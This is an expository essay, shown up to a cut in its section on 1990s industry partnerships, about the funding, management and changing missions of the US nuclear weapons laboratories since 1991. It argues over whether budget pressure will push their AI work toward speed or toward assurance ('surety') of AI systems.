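# The US nuclear weapons laboratories' search for missions since 1991, and the place of AI in it

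## The three weapons laboratories and what the end of the Cold War took from them

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three American laboratories that design and engineer nuclear weapons. The federal government owns them and private contractors run them. Between 1989 and 1993 they lost much of the work they were built to do, when the United States stopped designing and making new warheads and, after September 1992, stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in Nevada. The laboratories stayed open and have since taken on a series of other tasks alongside their remaining weapons work, including environmental cleanup, joint projects with companies, energy and climate research, supercomputing and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

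### Two physics laboratories and an engineering one

Los Alamos, in northern New Mexico, is the oldest of the three. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, founded it in 1943. The government added Livermore, in California, in 1952 because it wanted a second team to pursue different designs, particularly for thermonuclear (fusion) weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024), these two laboratories designed the "physics package", the part that produces the nuclear explosion, for every nuclear weapon the country has built. They competed for projects and facilities, and they also reviewed each other's work because secrecy prevented most outside review.

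Sandia began as Z Division, the field testing and engineering group at Los Alamos. Los Alamos began moving the group to a base near Albuquerque in late 1945, and it became a separate organisation on 1 November 1949. Sandia now has a second site in Livermore. According to *From Nuclear Weapons to Global Security* (Olmstead and Johnson, 2024), Sandia designs everything in a bomb or warhead except the physics package. That includes the systems that arm, fuze and fire the weapon. Sandia also fits the parts together, deals with the military services, and follows the weapon through production.

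Physicists at Los Alamos and Livermore try to determine whether a design will release the energy that calculations predict, while engineers at Sandia try to determine whether the finished weapon will behave as its designers intended after years in storage or a fall from a burning aircraft.

Each laboratory has other specialities. Los Alamos makes plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, so it is partly a factory. Livermore operates the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments. Sandia designs and makes electronics that can survive intense radiation. In fiscal year 2022, the workforce was about 11,300 at Los Alamos, 7,700 at Livermore and 14,100 at Sandia. US government fiscal years begin in October and are numbered by the year in which they end.

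### Who owns them, who runs them and who pays

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories. The Atomic Energy Commission, its civilian predecessor, took over weapons work after the Second World War, and DOE inherited that work in 1977. Since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, has run the weapons programme. Congress created NNSA partly because it was worried about lax security in the weapons complex. The Department of Defense builds and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines, and sets the military requirements for the warheads.

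Contractors manage the laboratories day to day, under an arrangement called "government-owned, contractor-operated". DOE decides what work a laboratory does, and the contractor has considerable freedom over how to do it. The University of California managed Los Alamos from 1943 and Livermore from 1952. The telephone company AT&T managed Sandia for more than four decades without a fee. It then decided that the job no longer suited its business, and handed over to the defence firm Martin Marietta in 1993.

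The present contractors do take fees. According to a July 2026 list of contracts from NNSA (2026), Triad National Security runs Los Alamos under a contract that lasts until October 2028. Triad consists of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research institute Battelle. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia. Both contracts reimburse the operator's costs and add a fee. In 2024, a consortium that included the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel ran Livermore.

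Most of the money comes through two annual laws. The National Defense Authorization Act approves NNSA's programmes and sets conditions on them, and the Energy and Water Development appropriation funds them. DOE and NNSA then divide each programme's money among the sites. The largest NNSA account, Weapons Activities, covers the design, production, certification and maintenance of nuclear warheads. It received $20.38 billion in fiscal 2026, about four-fifths of NNSA's regular budget, and the administration has requested $27.44 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

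Much of that money goes elsewhere, to four production plants, the Nevada test site, armed guards and the trucks that carry warheads. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) lists Livermore's share of the account in 2026 as $2.30 billion.

Other parts of NNSA and DOE pay the laboratories for work on nonproliferation, basic science, energy and cleanup. Agencies outside DOE, such as the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the CIA, buy research directly. This outside research used to be called "work for others"; officials now call it "strategic partnership projects".

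The importance of work for others depends heavily on the laboratory. Sandia has long practice in finding customers beyond the weapons programme. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2026), a campaign group that charts the laboratories' budget requests, estimates that such work will bring Sandia about $1.6 billion in 2027, or 28.7 percent of its total, against $3.5 billion for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos has little need of outside customers today. The group's chart puts its work for others at about $225 million in a budget of $7 billion, of which weapons take $6 billion. The figures for outside work are extrapolated from past years, but the gap between the laboratories is too wide for that to matter much.

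### Surety

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise, whether in a fire, in a crash or in the hands of someone without authority. Surety is the assurance that a weapon meets both requirements. They conflict because any lock or barrier added to prevent an unwanted explosion could also fail when a real order comes. In January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain and dropped four thermonuclear bombs. There was no nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the countryside. Soon afterwards Sandia received the job of devising a new approach to preventing accidental detonation. Its engineers also developed the permissive action link, a coded lock against unauthorised use. Sandia shares surety work with Los Alamos, which NNSA's *Los Alamos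 National Laboratory* describes as responsible for the safety and reliability of the nuclear package itself. Success in surety is harder to show a budget committee than a new design or a faster production line, because the result is an accident that does not happen.

### What stopped

At the end of the 1980s, more than 115,000 people worked on nuclear weapons at 14 facilities in 12 states. The stockpile had peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, and the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests during the Cold War. The laboratories worked in a cycle in which they designed a weapon, tested it, helped the factories build it, and monitored it in service while they began work on the next one.

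The production plants were the first to close. Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made plutonium parts, shut down in 1989, and by 1994 about 80 percent of the production facilities had closed, according to *Stewards of the Apocalypse* (2016), a chronology by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratories. By 1993 nobody was designing a new nuclear weapon, according to *Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*, a study that year by Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment. A year or so later, the Department of Energy's *The Los Alamos, Sandia, and Livermore Laboratories* confirmed that no new weapon was in development or production. The president still told the laboratories to preserve the skills for developing new weapons, in case the country wanted them again.

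The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992. That year Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on explosive tests, which President Clinton extended in 1993. He signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Weapons designers had used tests as the final check on their calculations. To replace them, DOE built up stockpile stewardship, a programme to maintain confidence in existing warheads without explosive tests.

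The moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted as a policy, which a president can change. In 2025 Donald Trump directed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, nuclear policy specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons, and that some people thought he meant nuclear explosions while others thought he meant missile tests. The Nevada experiment that NNSA (2026) announced in September 2026 used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of small nuclear explosions.

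### What happened to the money and the staff

The laboratories' budgets had not collapsed by 1993, even though their mission had. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures below are for the three laboratories together, in millions of 1993 dollars.

| | 1988 | 1991 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons research, development and testing | 1,254 | 1,022 | 976 or 1,050 |
| All activities related to nuclear weapons | 1,929 | 1,833 | 1,973 |
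| Total operating funds | 3,433 | 3,321 | 3,418 |

The study gives two totals for weapons research in 1993, which put the decline since 1988 at either 22 or 16 percent. Either way, the core of the laboratories' old work shrank while their total income barely changed.

Cleanup explains much of the difference. Half a century of weapons production had left a great deal of radioactive and chemical waste. Spending on it at the three laboratories from the weapons account rose from $42 million in 1988 to about $350 million in 1993, not adjusted for inflation. At least another $400 million in 1993 went to nonproliferation, the safety and security of the existing stockpile, and the decommissioning of surplus weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the headline shares of military work (67 percent at Livermore, 71 at Los Alamos and 78 at Sandia) therefore made the laboratories look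 more military than they were.

Livermore's operating funds fell by about 9 percent in real terms between 1992 and 1993, while those of Los Alamos and Sandia kept rising.

In 1993 the laboratories had over 24,000 regular employees, plus several thousand contract workers on site. The loss seems to have fallen on a much smaller group, the weapons designers. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, about a third of them left between 1989 and 1994. The Study Group cites no source for the figure, but it had little reason to exaggerate the laboratories' losses, since its general complaint is that they came through the period too well.

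Weapons budgets had also fallen in the early 1970s, and Sandia laid off staff for the first time in its history. After the oil crisis, the federal government ran a large programme of energy research under President Carter, and the laboratories took on some of the work. By 1979–80 defence accounted for only about half of the budget at Los Alamos, 60 percent at Livermore and 70 percent at Sandia. President Reagan's military build-up reversed this within a few years, and the laboratories dropped some of their new energy programmes. Their operating funds grew by 58 percent in real terms between 1979 and 1992, and defence money accounted for all of the growth in the 1980s.

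That episode might show that the laboratories take whatever work will keep them going and drop it when better-paid work returns. The Office of Technology Assessment argued instead that the big changes of mission came from presidents, their cabinets and Congress, and that the laboratories followed. It pointed to Oak Ridge, a DOE laboratory in Tennessee that does mostly civilian research. From the 1960s, Oak Ridge's director tried to diversify on the laboratory's own initiative into desalination, civil defence and large-scale biology, but each grand plan dwindled into a set of small projects. It seems that a laboratory can look for a new mission but needs somebody in Washington to pay for one on a large scale.

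In the mid-1990s Washington was openly looking for additional missions for the laboratories. Victor Reis, the DOE official in charge of the weapons programme, wrote in the preface to the Department of Energy report that it was "essential" to preserve the laboratories' expertise, and that the challenge was to match their capabilities to national needs. National security was to remain the primary mission, but he listed other candidates ranging from pollution prevention and genetics to fusion power and the "information superhighway". For these other missions, the government fairly clearly started with the laboratories it had and then looked for uses for them.

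Thirty years on, AI has joined the list of missions. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy (DOE) to speed up science with AI. Earlier that year Congress had given NNSA $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI", an item listed in DOE's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The wording proves little by itself, because the same list of funded items includes money to "accelerate" construction, a new warhead and uranium centrifuges.

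It also suggests how much the laboratories' position has changed since 1993. Weapons work is back, and NNSA (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in April that its role in national security was greater than at any point since the Manhattan Project. Did the laboratories need new reasons to exist after 1991, and is AI the latest of them? Or do they now have more of their old work than they can easily do, and want to use AI to do it faster?

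## The argument that money and survival will decide what the laboratories do with AI

One way to answer these questions is to look at what keeps a laboratory open. Every year a director must pay for thousands of staff and very expensive machines. If paying for them is the director's main worry, the laboratories will do whatever AI work somebody will fund, and at the moment sponsors seem to want speed. This argument has five premises, and evidence could disprove any of them.

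1. Laboratory leaders act to keep their staff, facilities and budgets. This would be false if directors had regularly turned down money for work their staff could do, or closed facilities they could have kept. The early 1990s are the best place to look, because directors then had the most to lose ("Partnerships with industry and the dispute over conversion, 1991 to 1996").
2. The weapons mission alone does not secure these things. Evidence against this would be weapons budgets that covered staff and facilities in lean years as well as good ones, while other work came and went without much effect ("Energy, climate, biology and work for other agencies").
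3. Sponsors pay more readily for speed and new capability than for assurance. A large and lasting programme whose product is confidence would count against this ("Stockpile stewardship: confidence in warheads without testing them" and "Supercomputing from weapons codes to exascale").
4. The AI money that reaches the laboratories comes with demands for speed. This would be false if most of the money came with targets for accuracy, reliability or safety ("AI for science and the Genesis Mission").
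5. Nobody pays comparably for AI surety, meaning assurance that an AI system does what it should and fails safely. A surety programme half the size of the spending on speed would refute this, and one a hundredth of the size would not. Anything in between is a matter of judgement ("AI surety work at the laboratories and who pays for it").

If all five are true, the laboratories' main role in AI will be acceleration, with most of their AI money and staff going into producing research, designs or parts faster or more cheaply.

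The last two premises are nearly enough to support the conclusion on their own. If sponsors pay for speed and nobody pays for surety, the laboratories will mostly work on speed, even if their directors care nothing for survival. The claim about survival matters when the funding changes, because a director who wants above all to keep the laboratory running will move into surety as soon as someone pays for it, and will probably look for a sponsor willing to do so.

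The claim that sponsors prefer speed to assurance is the least well supported of the five. There is a good reason to believe it, since success in surety is so hard to show a budget committee. Two laboratory directors have also given chapters titles that emphasize speed, though titles are weak evidence. In *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), a collection from Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, Kim Budil of Livermore called her chapter "Agile Innovation" and Thom Mason of Los Alamos called his "Rapid Response to Urgent and Emerging Requirements".

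Stockpile stewardship is evidence on the other side, because it is itself a programme of assurance. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who began studying Livermore's scientists in 1987, writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* that its budget began at $4.5 billion a year and had passed $8 billion by 2015. Some of that money bought lasers and supercomputers, which are new capabilities as well as means of assurance, so the example doesn't fully refute the premise. But it shows that the government will pay a great deal for assurance when it thinks it needs it.

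### Resource dependence

The argument draws on a theory from the study of companies. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, argued that every organisation relies on others for money, materials and customers, and has to manage those relationships to survive. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of the book and its influence, write that under the theory managers want to keep the organisation alive and increase their own freedom of action, while keeping their dealings with suppliers and customers stable.

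The theory borrows its idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. A and B can each have power over the other. General Motors once depended on Fisher Body because nobody else could supply car bodies in volume, and Fisher depended on General Motors because it bought most of them.

The weapons laboratories need federal money, and the government needs the laboratory directors to vouch for the warheads. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, a requirement for annual certification arrived with the test ban treaty in 1996, and a year or two later Congress protected directors from dismissal over their opinions about the stockpile. Mello (2014), in *The Future of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) laboratories*, a memo to a federal commission, accused the laboratories of using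 the certification letter to blackmail the government whenever it considered cuts. Mello runs the Study Group and was asking the commission to halve the combined budget of Los Alamos and Livermore, so his is the harshest description of the relationship, but the dependence is real. A commentator for the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, wondered how laboratories that depend on federal money could influence federal policy, and guessed that the answer was campaign contributions from the companies that run them. The government's need for the directors' signatures seems a simpler explanation.

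*Resource Dependence Theory* (Hillman, Withers and Collins, 2009), another review with the same main title, lists five options for a dependent organisation from Pfeffer and Salancik's book: mergers, joint ventures and other partnerships, seats on the board, political action, and changes of chief executive. A government-owned laboratory can't buy its rivals or choose its owner, but it can form partnerships with companies and try to influence politicians. It can also diversify, which Pfeffer and Salancik saw as a way to become less dependent on a dominant partner.

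This affects the premise that the weapons mission is not enough. If directors want freedom as well as safety, they have a reason to look for other sponsors even when the weapons budget is growing. Taking on new missions in a well-funded year would then not prove that the laboratory needed the money.

The theory also gives a reason to expect the laboratories to obey DOE. Pfeffer and Salancik studied how American defence contractors responded to women looking for jobs when the government wanted employers to hire more women. The contractors that depended most on government business gave the most positive replies. Israeli managers whose firms sold more to the government were willing to give up more profit to invest in an area it wanted to develop. By the same logic, Los Alamos, which has few outside customers, should follow DOE's wishes on AI more closely than Sandia, which has many. Sandia would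 have more room to do surety work if its other customers wanted it.

Davis and Cobb find it hard to dispute that power often matters as much as profit, but they point out that much of the theory's original evidence compared whole industries rather than individual firms. A pattern among groups may not hold for their members. In a classic example from 1950, American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the country. Pfeffer and Salancik also reported a pattern in how often competitors shared directors, a practice that had been illegal since 1914. Their industry categories were probably so broad that paint makers and perfume makers counted as competitors. Many of the companies that diversified in the 1960s and 1970s lost their independence in the takeovers of the 1980s, so diversification was a poor way to survive.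 The three government laboratories don't face hostile takeovers, but the theory is still at best a useful analogy for them.

There is better evidence that laboratories outlive their missions. Hallonsten and Heinze (2016), in *Preservation of the Laboratory Is Not a Mission*, asked why none of the national laboratories they studied in Germany and the United States had closed. (The title quotes the businessman David Packard, who chaired a federal review and reportedly alarmed laboratory directors.) American laboratory budgets fell in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, but every laboratory survived.

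Hallonsten and Heinze argue that laboratories change by small additions. SLAC, in California, opened in the 1960s to study subatomic particles. In the 1970s, other scientists began using the intense X-rays from one of its machines as a sideline. By the early 1990s they had taken over the machine, and SLAC no longer runs particle physics experiments of its own. Hallonsten and Heinze call the first stage of such a change "layering", because the new activity sits on top of the old one. AI at the weapons laboratories looks like such a layer, on top of the weapons codes and supercomputers. SLAC's history suggests that a layer can eventually become a laboratory's main work.

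They left out the weapons laboratories, whose work is secret, and did not try to establish what caused the changes, though they mention enterprising staff, laboratory leaders, nearby universities and federal sponsors as likely causes. A laboratory may survive because its leaders fight for it or because nobody in government wants to close it.

### The iron triangle and the case of Livermore

The other theory behind the argument is about politics. Adams (1981), in *The Politics of Defense Contracting*, described an "iron triangle" of Congress, the Pentagon and the defence contractors. The agency wants a bigger programme, committee members want jobs in their districts, and the contractor wants the contract. All three gain when the programme continues, and outsiders find it hard to gain influence. For the laboratories, the three corners would be NNSA, the committees that approve and fund it,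 and the contractors that run the sites.

The political scientist Hugh Heclo called the idea of a closed triangle "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete" in his chapter *The Relationship Between Politics and Administration*. He argued that people who look for such a triangle miss the looser "issue networks" of specialists who increasingly influence government. His objection has some force for AI, where the White House, technology companies and university scientists all have a say.

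A more basic difficulty is that an iron triangle would explain why programmes grow and rarely end, but not why they should focus on speed. A large surety programme would bring just as many salaries to New Mexico.

*Eternal Hunger* (Zupo, 2025), an undergraduate thesis from the University of Oregon, applies both theories to Livermore. Zupo argues that the laboratory learned early to win money by promising a weapon first and working out the physics later. After its first three tests failed, people in government called for it to close. In 1956 Edward Teller, one of the laboratory's founders, promised the Navy a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine missile. Many experts doubted that anyone could build it. The Navy paid, Livermore's budget and staff grew, and the first warheads went to sea in 1960.

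When Livermore faced a possible test ban, it promoted Plowshare, a plan to use nuclear explosions for mining and digging harbours. Plowshare led to 27 tests before it ended in 1977, but no major civilian use. Zupo treats it as a way to keep the money for testing by presenting the tests as peaceful.

The most ambitious claim in Zupo's thesis is that the laboratories supported New START, the 2010 arms treaty with Russia, in exchange for money. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, reported that existing warheads could last decades longer without losing reliability. All three laboratory directors wrote letters questioning how certain the findings were. In 2010 the administration announced a large increase in weapons spending, and the Pentagon agreed to transfer $5.7 billion to NNSA over five years. The directors testified in favour of the treaty that July, and the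 Senate approved it in December.

The dates fit a trade, but they also fit a bargain between the White House and Republican senators from which the laboratories happened to benefit. Zupo relies on a report by a pseudonymous writer that the Los Alamos Study Group published, though he checked its timeline against public documents. He acknowledges that he didn't run the standard tests for cause and effect. He also compares the 36 percent of Livermore's 1991 budget that went to nuclear weapons research and development with the 84.3 percent for weapons activities in its 2024 request. This comparison overstates the rise because the later figure covers a wider range of work.

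If Zupo is right, directors do act to keep their budgets. But in his account, Livermore fought to keep its weapons work because weapons brought in the most money, and used other projects as cover or insurance. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that the weapons mission is not enough. By contrast, the Los Alamos Study Group expected in 2016 that a "workload and mission crisis" would spread across the whole weapons complex in the 2020s unless Congress paid for new warheads. Congress has since paid for them, so the premise is much less plausible now than it was in 1993 or even 2016. The laboratories may still use AI mainly for speed, but because they have too much work, not too little.

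### What else could explain their choices

Presidents and Congress may instead decide what the laboratories do with AI. The Office of Technology Assessment took this view of the laboratories' earlier changes of mission. The formal arrangements support it, since NNSA headquarters gives the laboratories guidance on policy, priorities and funding, according to the National Academies. Even Mello, who thinks the laboratories have far too much power, describes nearly the reverse of a laboratory seeking funds. He complains that for decades politicians have set the laboratories' budgets with little regard for the mission, and that the laboratories then had to find ways to spend the extra money.

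If politicians decide what the laboratories do with AI, the work should change and the laboratories should reorganise after elections and executive orders. If the laboratories are acting to secure money and survive, their leaders should propose AI programmes before anyone in Washington asks for them, and push hardest when other funding is short. Under both explanations, AI work would accelerate if Washington wanted it to, so the order of events is more useful than the outcome for telling them apart.

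British weapons scientists do not seem to have pushed for a return to nuclear testing in 1961. That year the Soviet Union broke a three-year pause in testing, and Britain and the United States agreed to start again. Moore's archival research in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* found that the British government was very reluctant to resume testing and that neither the military nor the atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it. Ministers found it convenient to call the tests technically necessary, but the tests' real purpose was to support the United States. The scientists were also working hard on ways to detect other countries' tests, which a ban would require. Unlike the United States, however, Britain did not have two design laboratories competing for the same money.

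Professional culture is another possible influence on what the laboratories do with AI. Gusterson, an anthropologist, studied the physicists at Livermore. MIT News reported, in an article about his book on the laboratory, that three-quarters of them were active Christians and that an unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. They differed in their politics and beliefs, but their work united them. Nuclear tests tested the designers as well as the weapons, and young scientists learned their trade and earned their standing by taking part. When testing ended, stockpile stewardship gave the physicists new ways to train people and to decide whose judgement to trust.

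On this view, staff will welcome AI that lets them display skill and resist AI that replaces it, whatever the budget. Surety work would do well wherever finding an error earns respect. One sign of such an attitude came in 1995, when a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer code is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of their own good judgement. But the laboratories' cultures differ. According to Zupo, a Los Alamos scientist told the *Washington Post* in 1978 that Livermore "believes it's God's work to build bigger and better warheads". Los Alamos was Livermore's rival, but the story of the submarine warhead suggests he had a point. If culture matters most, laboratories with similar funding should do noticeably different things with AI.

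The history of nuclear testing gives some reason to doubt another explanation, that the laboratories take on the work the weapons require and will use AI where it solves a problem that nothing else does. The laboratories described testing as a technical need, and in the 1980s Livermore's official position was that nobody could be sure of ageing warheads without it. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer there, publicly disagreed. He thought that experienced designers could judge the old weapons and that factories could replace them with identical copies. Gusterson points out that within about a decade the laboratory had dropped its claim that testing was essential. Computers and experiments had improved, but changes in the physics of ageing warheads are unlikely to explain such a quick reversal.

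A meeting in Washington in May 1993 probably did more than any technical finding to change that opinion. The law still allowed up to fifteen more tests. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, asked the laboratory directors to make the case for these tests, and to their dismay she also invited Kidder and two other physicists who favoured a ban. Gusterson interviewed ten people who were there. They gave differing accounts, but all said that the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one director offered to keep the stockpile reliable without tests, if the laboratories received the same resources as before.

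This is about as close as anyone has come to observing the survival incentive directly. The other explanations also play a part, since a politician had forced the issue and the offer was technically credible. But the director offered assurance because the government would now pay for it. The wish to survive will push a laboratory towards whatever its sponsors want, which isn't necessarily speed.

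The explanations differ most clearly over work that has no sponsor of its own. If the laboratories choose work in order to survive, AI surety will stay small until somebody funds it. But if they are guided by culture or technical need, weapons scientists will check their AI models anyway and charge the time to their ordinary programmes, so the work would not appear in any budget as AI surety.

### Telling acceleration from surety

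A sponsor's measures of success are a better guide to what it is buying than the project's description, since almost anyone asking for money will say that a project is both faster and safer. The sponsor is buying acceleration if success means less time, lower cost or more output, and surety if it means a lower probability of failure or better grounds for confidence in an estimate.

Some projects are hard to classify. Suppose engineers want to know whether a warhead could detonate in a fuel fire. A detailed simulation of one fire takes ten hours. They run it several thousand times with different winds, temperatures and damage, and use the results to train a surrogate, an AI model that predicts the simulation's outcome in a thousandth of a second.

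The engineers want to show that the chance of disaster is below one in a million. If they run *N* independent cases and see no failures, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the probability of failure is below about 3/*N*, so they need three million cases. Running those on the original code would take a single computer about 3,400 years, while the surrogate takes 50 minutes.

But the three million cases were run on the surrogate, and the surrogate can be wrong. The chance that the detailed simulation would show a disaster can be no greater than the sum of two probabilities:

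P(disaster) ≤ P(surrogate predicts disaster) + P(disaster that the surrogate misses)

The three million fast runs only limit the first term. To limit the second, the engineers have to compare the surrogate with fresh runs of the slow code. If they make 3,000 comparisons and find no missed disaster, they know only that the second term is below about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too weak. They can tighten that limit by concentrating the slow runs on the conditions where a disaster is most likely. They also have to ask whether the slow code describes real fires correctly, and a faster surrogate won't help with any of this.

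So a sponsor who asks for more simulations per hour is paying for acceleration, even though the subject is weapon safety, whereas one who asks for a proven limit on the chance of disaster is paying for surety and must also fund the slow comparisons. The second sponsor gets surety about both the surrogate and the warhead, because nobody can use the surrogate to vouch for the warhead without first vouching for the surrogate.

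Error estimates are most obviously useful for surety, but they can also serve acceleration. A model might predict the strength of a new alloy and give a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Researchers can test that claim on alloys the model has never seen. If the true value falls inside the range only 60 percent of the time, the model is overconfident, and a sponsor who cares about surety will want that fixed. Another sponsor may want the ranges to help choose experiments. If researchers make the alloys the model is least certain about, they learn more from each one and might finish after 40 experiments instead of 200. That sponsor wants acceleration and measures it by the experiments saved, though the software may be identical.

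The records of old nuclear tests are a third case. The United States no longer conducts these tests, so the film, instrument readings and notebooks are irreplaceable. If a laboratory scans them and adds an AI search tool, a designer can find in minutes what used to take weeks in an archive. A sponsor who counts pages scanned or hours saved is paying for acceleration. Sponsors pay for surety when they ask scientists to use the records to measure a weapons code's errors, by checking it against tests that nobody used to adjust it. The two aims can conflict, since a target for pages per day can discourage staff from checking whether the software has misread a number.

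All of these projects can serve both purposes, and some sponsors will want both. The test is whether the sponsor would renew the funding if the project succeeded on one measure and failed on the other. The surrogate might run a million times faster than the old code without any improvement in the limit on the chance of disaster, or the limit might improve while the work takes as long as before. A sponsor who would object to both results is paying for both purposes, and the project belongs under both headings. A project whose only stated target is speed counts as acceleration, even if an engineer is using the results to make a weapon safer.

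## Partnerships with industry and the dispute over conversion, 1991 to 1996

In August 1992 the local newspaper quoted Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, as saying that the remaining defence work "isn't going to require a billion-dollar laboratory in the future". Los Alamos was a laboratory of that size, and Hecker thought he had only a few years to transform it. If directors act to keep their staff, facilities and budgets, their next actions should show it.

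### Conversion and diversification

Mello and Oberteuffer (1992), in *The Conversion of Los Alamos National Laboratory to a Peacetime Mission*, reported Hecker's remark and set out the choices. They belonged to the Los Alamos Study Group and were writing for another campaign group, Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety. They used "conversion" to mean an orderly change from mostly military to mostly civilian work, and "diversification" to mean adding new work to a laboratory that still worked mainly on nuclear weapons. A weapons laboratory's project with a carmaker would therefore count as diversification unless such projects replaced most of its weapons work.

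The activists wanted conversion and distrusted diversification, because a laboratory could diversify indefinitely without giving anything up. Mello and Oberteuffer argued that Los Alamos would have to refuse more weapons work before it could attract large civilian missions, and that under DOE's management refusing would amount to "open rebellion". They would have accepted a smaller laboratory, with fewer jobs, that looked after a shrinking stockpile, took warheads apart and worked on nonproliferation. One of their examples of successful conversion was an air force base in Roswell, New Mexico, which closed in the 1960s. The closure badly damaged the town's economy, but businesses moved onto the base and eventually brought in more than the Air Force had.

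Representative George Brown of California, who chaired the House science committee, wanted to convert one of the three laboratories to civilian work. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the plan he sent to the energy secretary in February 1992. Livermore would become a civilian laboratory for critical technologies, all nuclear weapons work would go to Los Alamos, and Sandia would concentrate on verifying arms treaties and passing technology to industry. Nuclear tests would stop within three years. Spending on weapons research, development and testing would fall over four years from nearly $3 billion a year to about half that, and the savings could pay for civilian research.

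Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana preferred diversification. His bill, which the Senate passed in July 1992, directed the laboratories to form partnerships with companies in fields such as computing, manufacturing and energy, in addition to their defence work. Contributors to The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, objected that October that work done "in addition" to defence would always come second. They wanted to reverse the laboratories' division of effort, then about three-quarters weapons and one-quarter everything else. They also disliked Brown's plan, because commercial electronics had overtaken military electronics in many areas and they thought a separate civilian laboratory would cut weapons engineers off from the better technology.

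President Bush's energy secretary, James Watkins, got nearly the opposite advice from his own task force in July 1992. It said the weapons laboratories should concentrate on nuclear defence and shrink as necessary. It even wanted to limit their other work for the Pentagon, so that they would not rely on that work to maintain their size. It also suggested that Sandia might spend up to 20 percent of its research budget on joint projects with industry, which is hard to reconcile with its other advice.

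President Clinton and Vice President Gore firmly supported diversification. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Labs Seeking Defense Conversion Work Face Hurdles*, from September 1993, they wanted federal research to help American companies compete with foreign ones, and promised to fund it much more aggressively than Bush had. The article also quoted Erich Bloch, a former director of the National Science Foundation, who thought the only way to reform the laboratories was to cut their budgets drastically and make them prove their worth in the market.

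The laboratories also could not rely on all of their local politicians. New Mexico's delegation in Congress reliably supported money for Los Alamos and Sandia. But a Livermore activist told Mello and Oberteuffer that the district's congressman, Pete Stark, was urging constituents to sue the laboratory as often as they could. If so, Livermore lacked the support from its own congressman that an iron triangle would depend on.

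### How a CRADA worked

The weapons laboratories diversified mainly through cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), contracts under which a federal laboratory and a company share the work of a project. Congress created these agreements in 1986 for laboratories whose scientists are federal employees. The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 extended them to laboratories run by contractors, including the three weapons laboratories. DOE's contractor-run laboratories started no agreements until April 1991 because DOE first had to amend its contracts with the operators, according to *Opportunities to Improve DOE's CRADAs* (1994), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO).

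Each side paid for its own part of the work. A company could give the laboratory money, but the law forbade the laboratory to give money to the company, so the laboratory contributed staff time, equipment and the use of its facilities. DOE funded the laboratory's share and generally expected the company to contribute at least as much, in cash or in kind, usually through its own engineers' time.

The two sides negotiated the rights to inventions in advance. Usually whoever made an invention owned it and the other side received a licence. They could keep the results confidential for up to five years. DOE also wanted companies to make any resulting products mainly in the United States, or show that the American economy would benefit in some other way. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002) found that this clause caused particular trouble with multinationals such as IBM and Procter & Gamble, which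 did not want to limit where they could manufacture in the future.

Approval was slow. Most projects first had to win funding in a competition that DOE headquarters held among its laboratories, and the weapons programme could support only about one proposal in nine. DOE then had up to 90 days to approve a joint work statement, which set out the project's purpose and each side's responsibilities, and another 30 days to approve the agreement itself. In 1991 and 1992, a simple agreement between one company and one laboratory took an average of seven and a half months at the four DOE laboratories that GAO examined, compared with about six weeks at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that exists partly to help industry, and three months at an Army laboratory.

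NIST and the Army let their laboratories choose their own projects and pay for them from ordinary research budgets. In those two years, NIST started about nine agreements for every hundred scientists and engineers, the Army seven and DOE 0.4. DOE's projects were larger, but the auditors calculated that even if they were four or five times as large, DOE was still putting a smaller share of its resources into them than the other two.

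### The Office of Technology Assessment's doubts

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defense Conversion* (1993) found that companies wanted to work with the weapons laboratories. Industry's own research spending had stagnated since 1989, and many firms were deep in debt after the 1980s, so they were glad to share the risk of long projects with the government. The Clinton administration and many members of Congress hoped eventually to spend between $500 million and $1 billion a year on CRADAs at DOE laboratories. The office thought a few years would be enough to find out whether the agreements already signed were producing anything useful.

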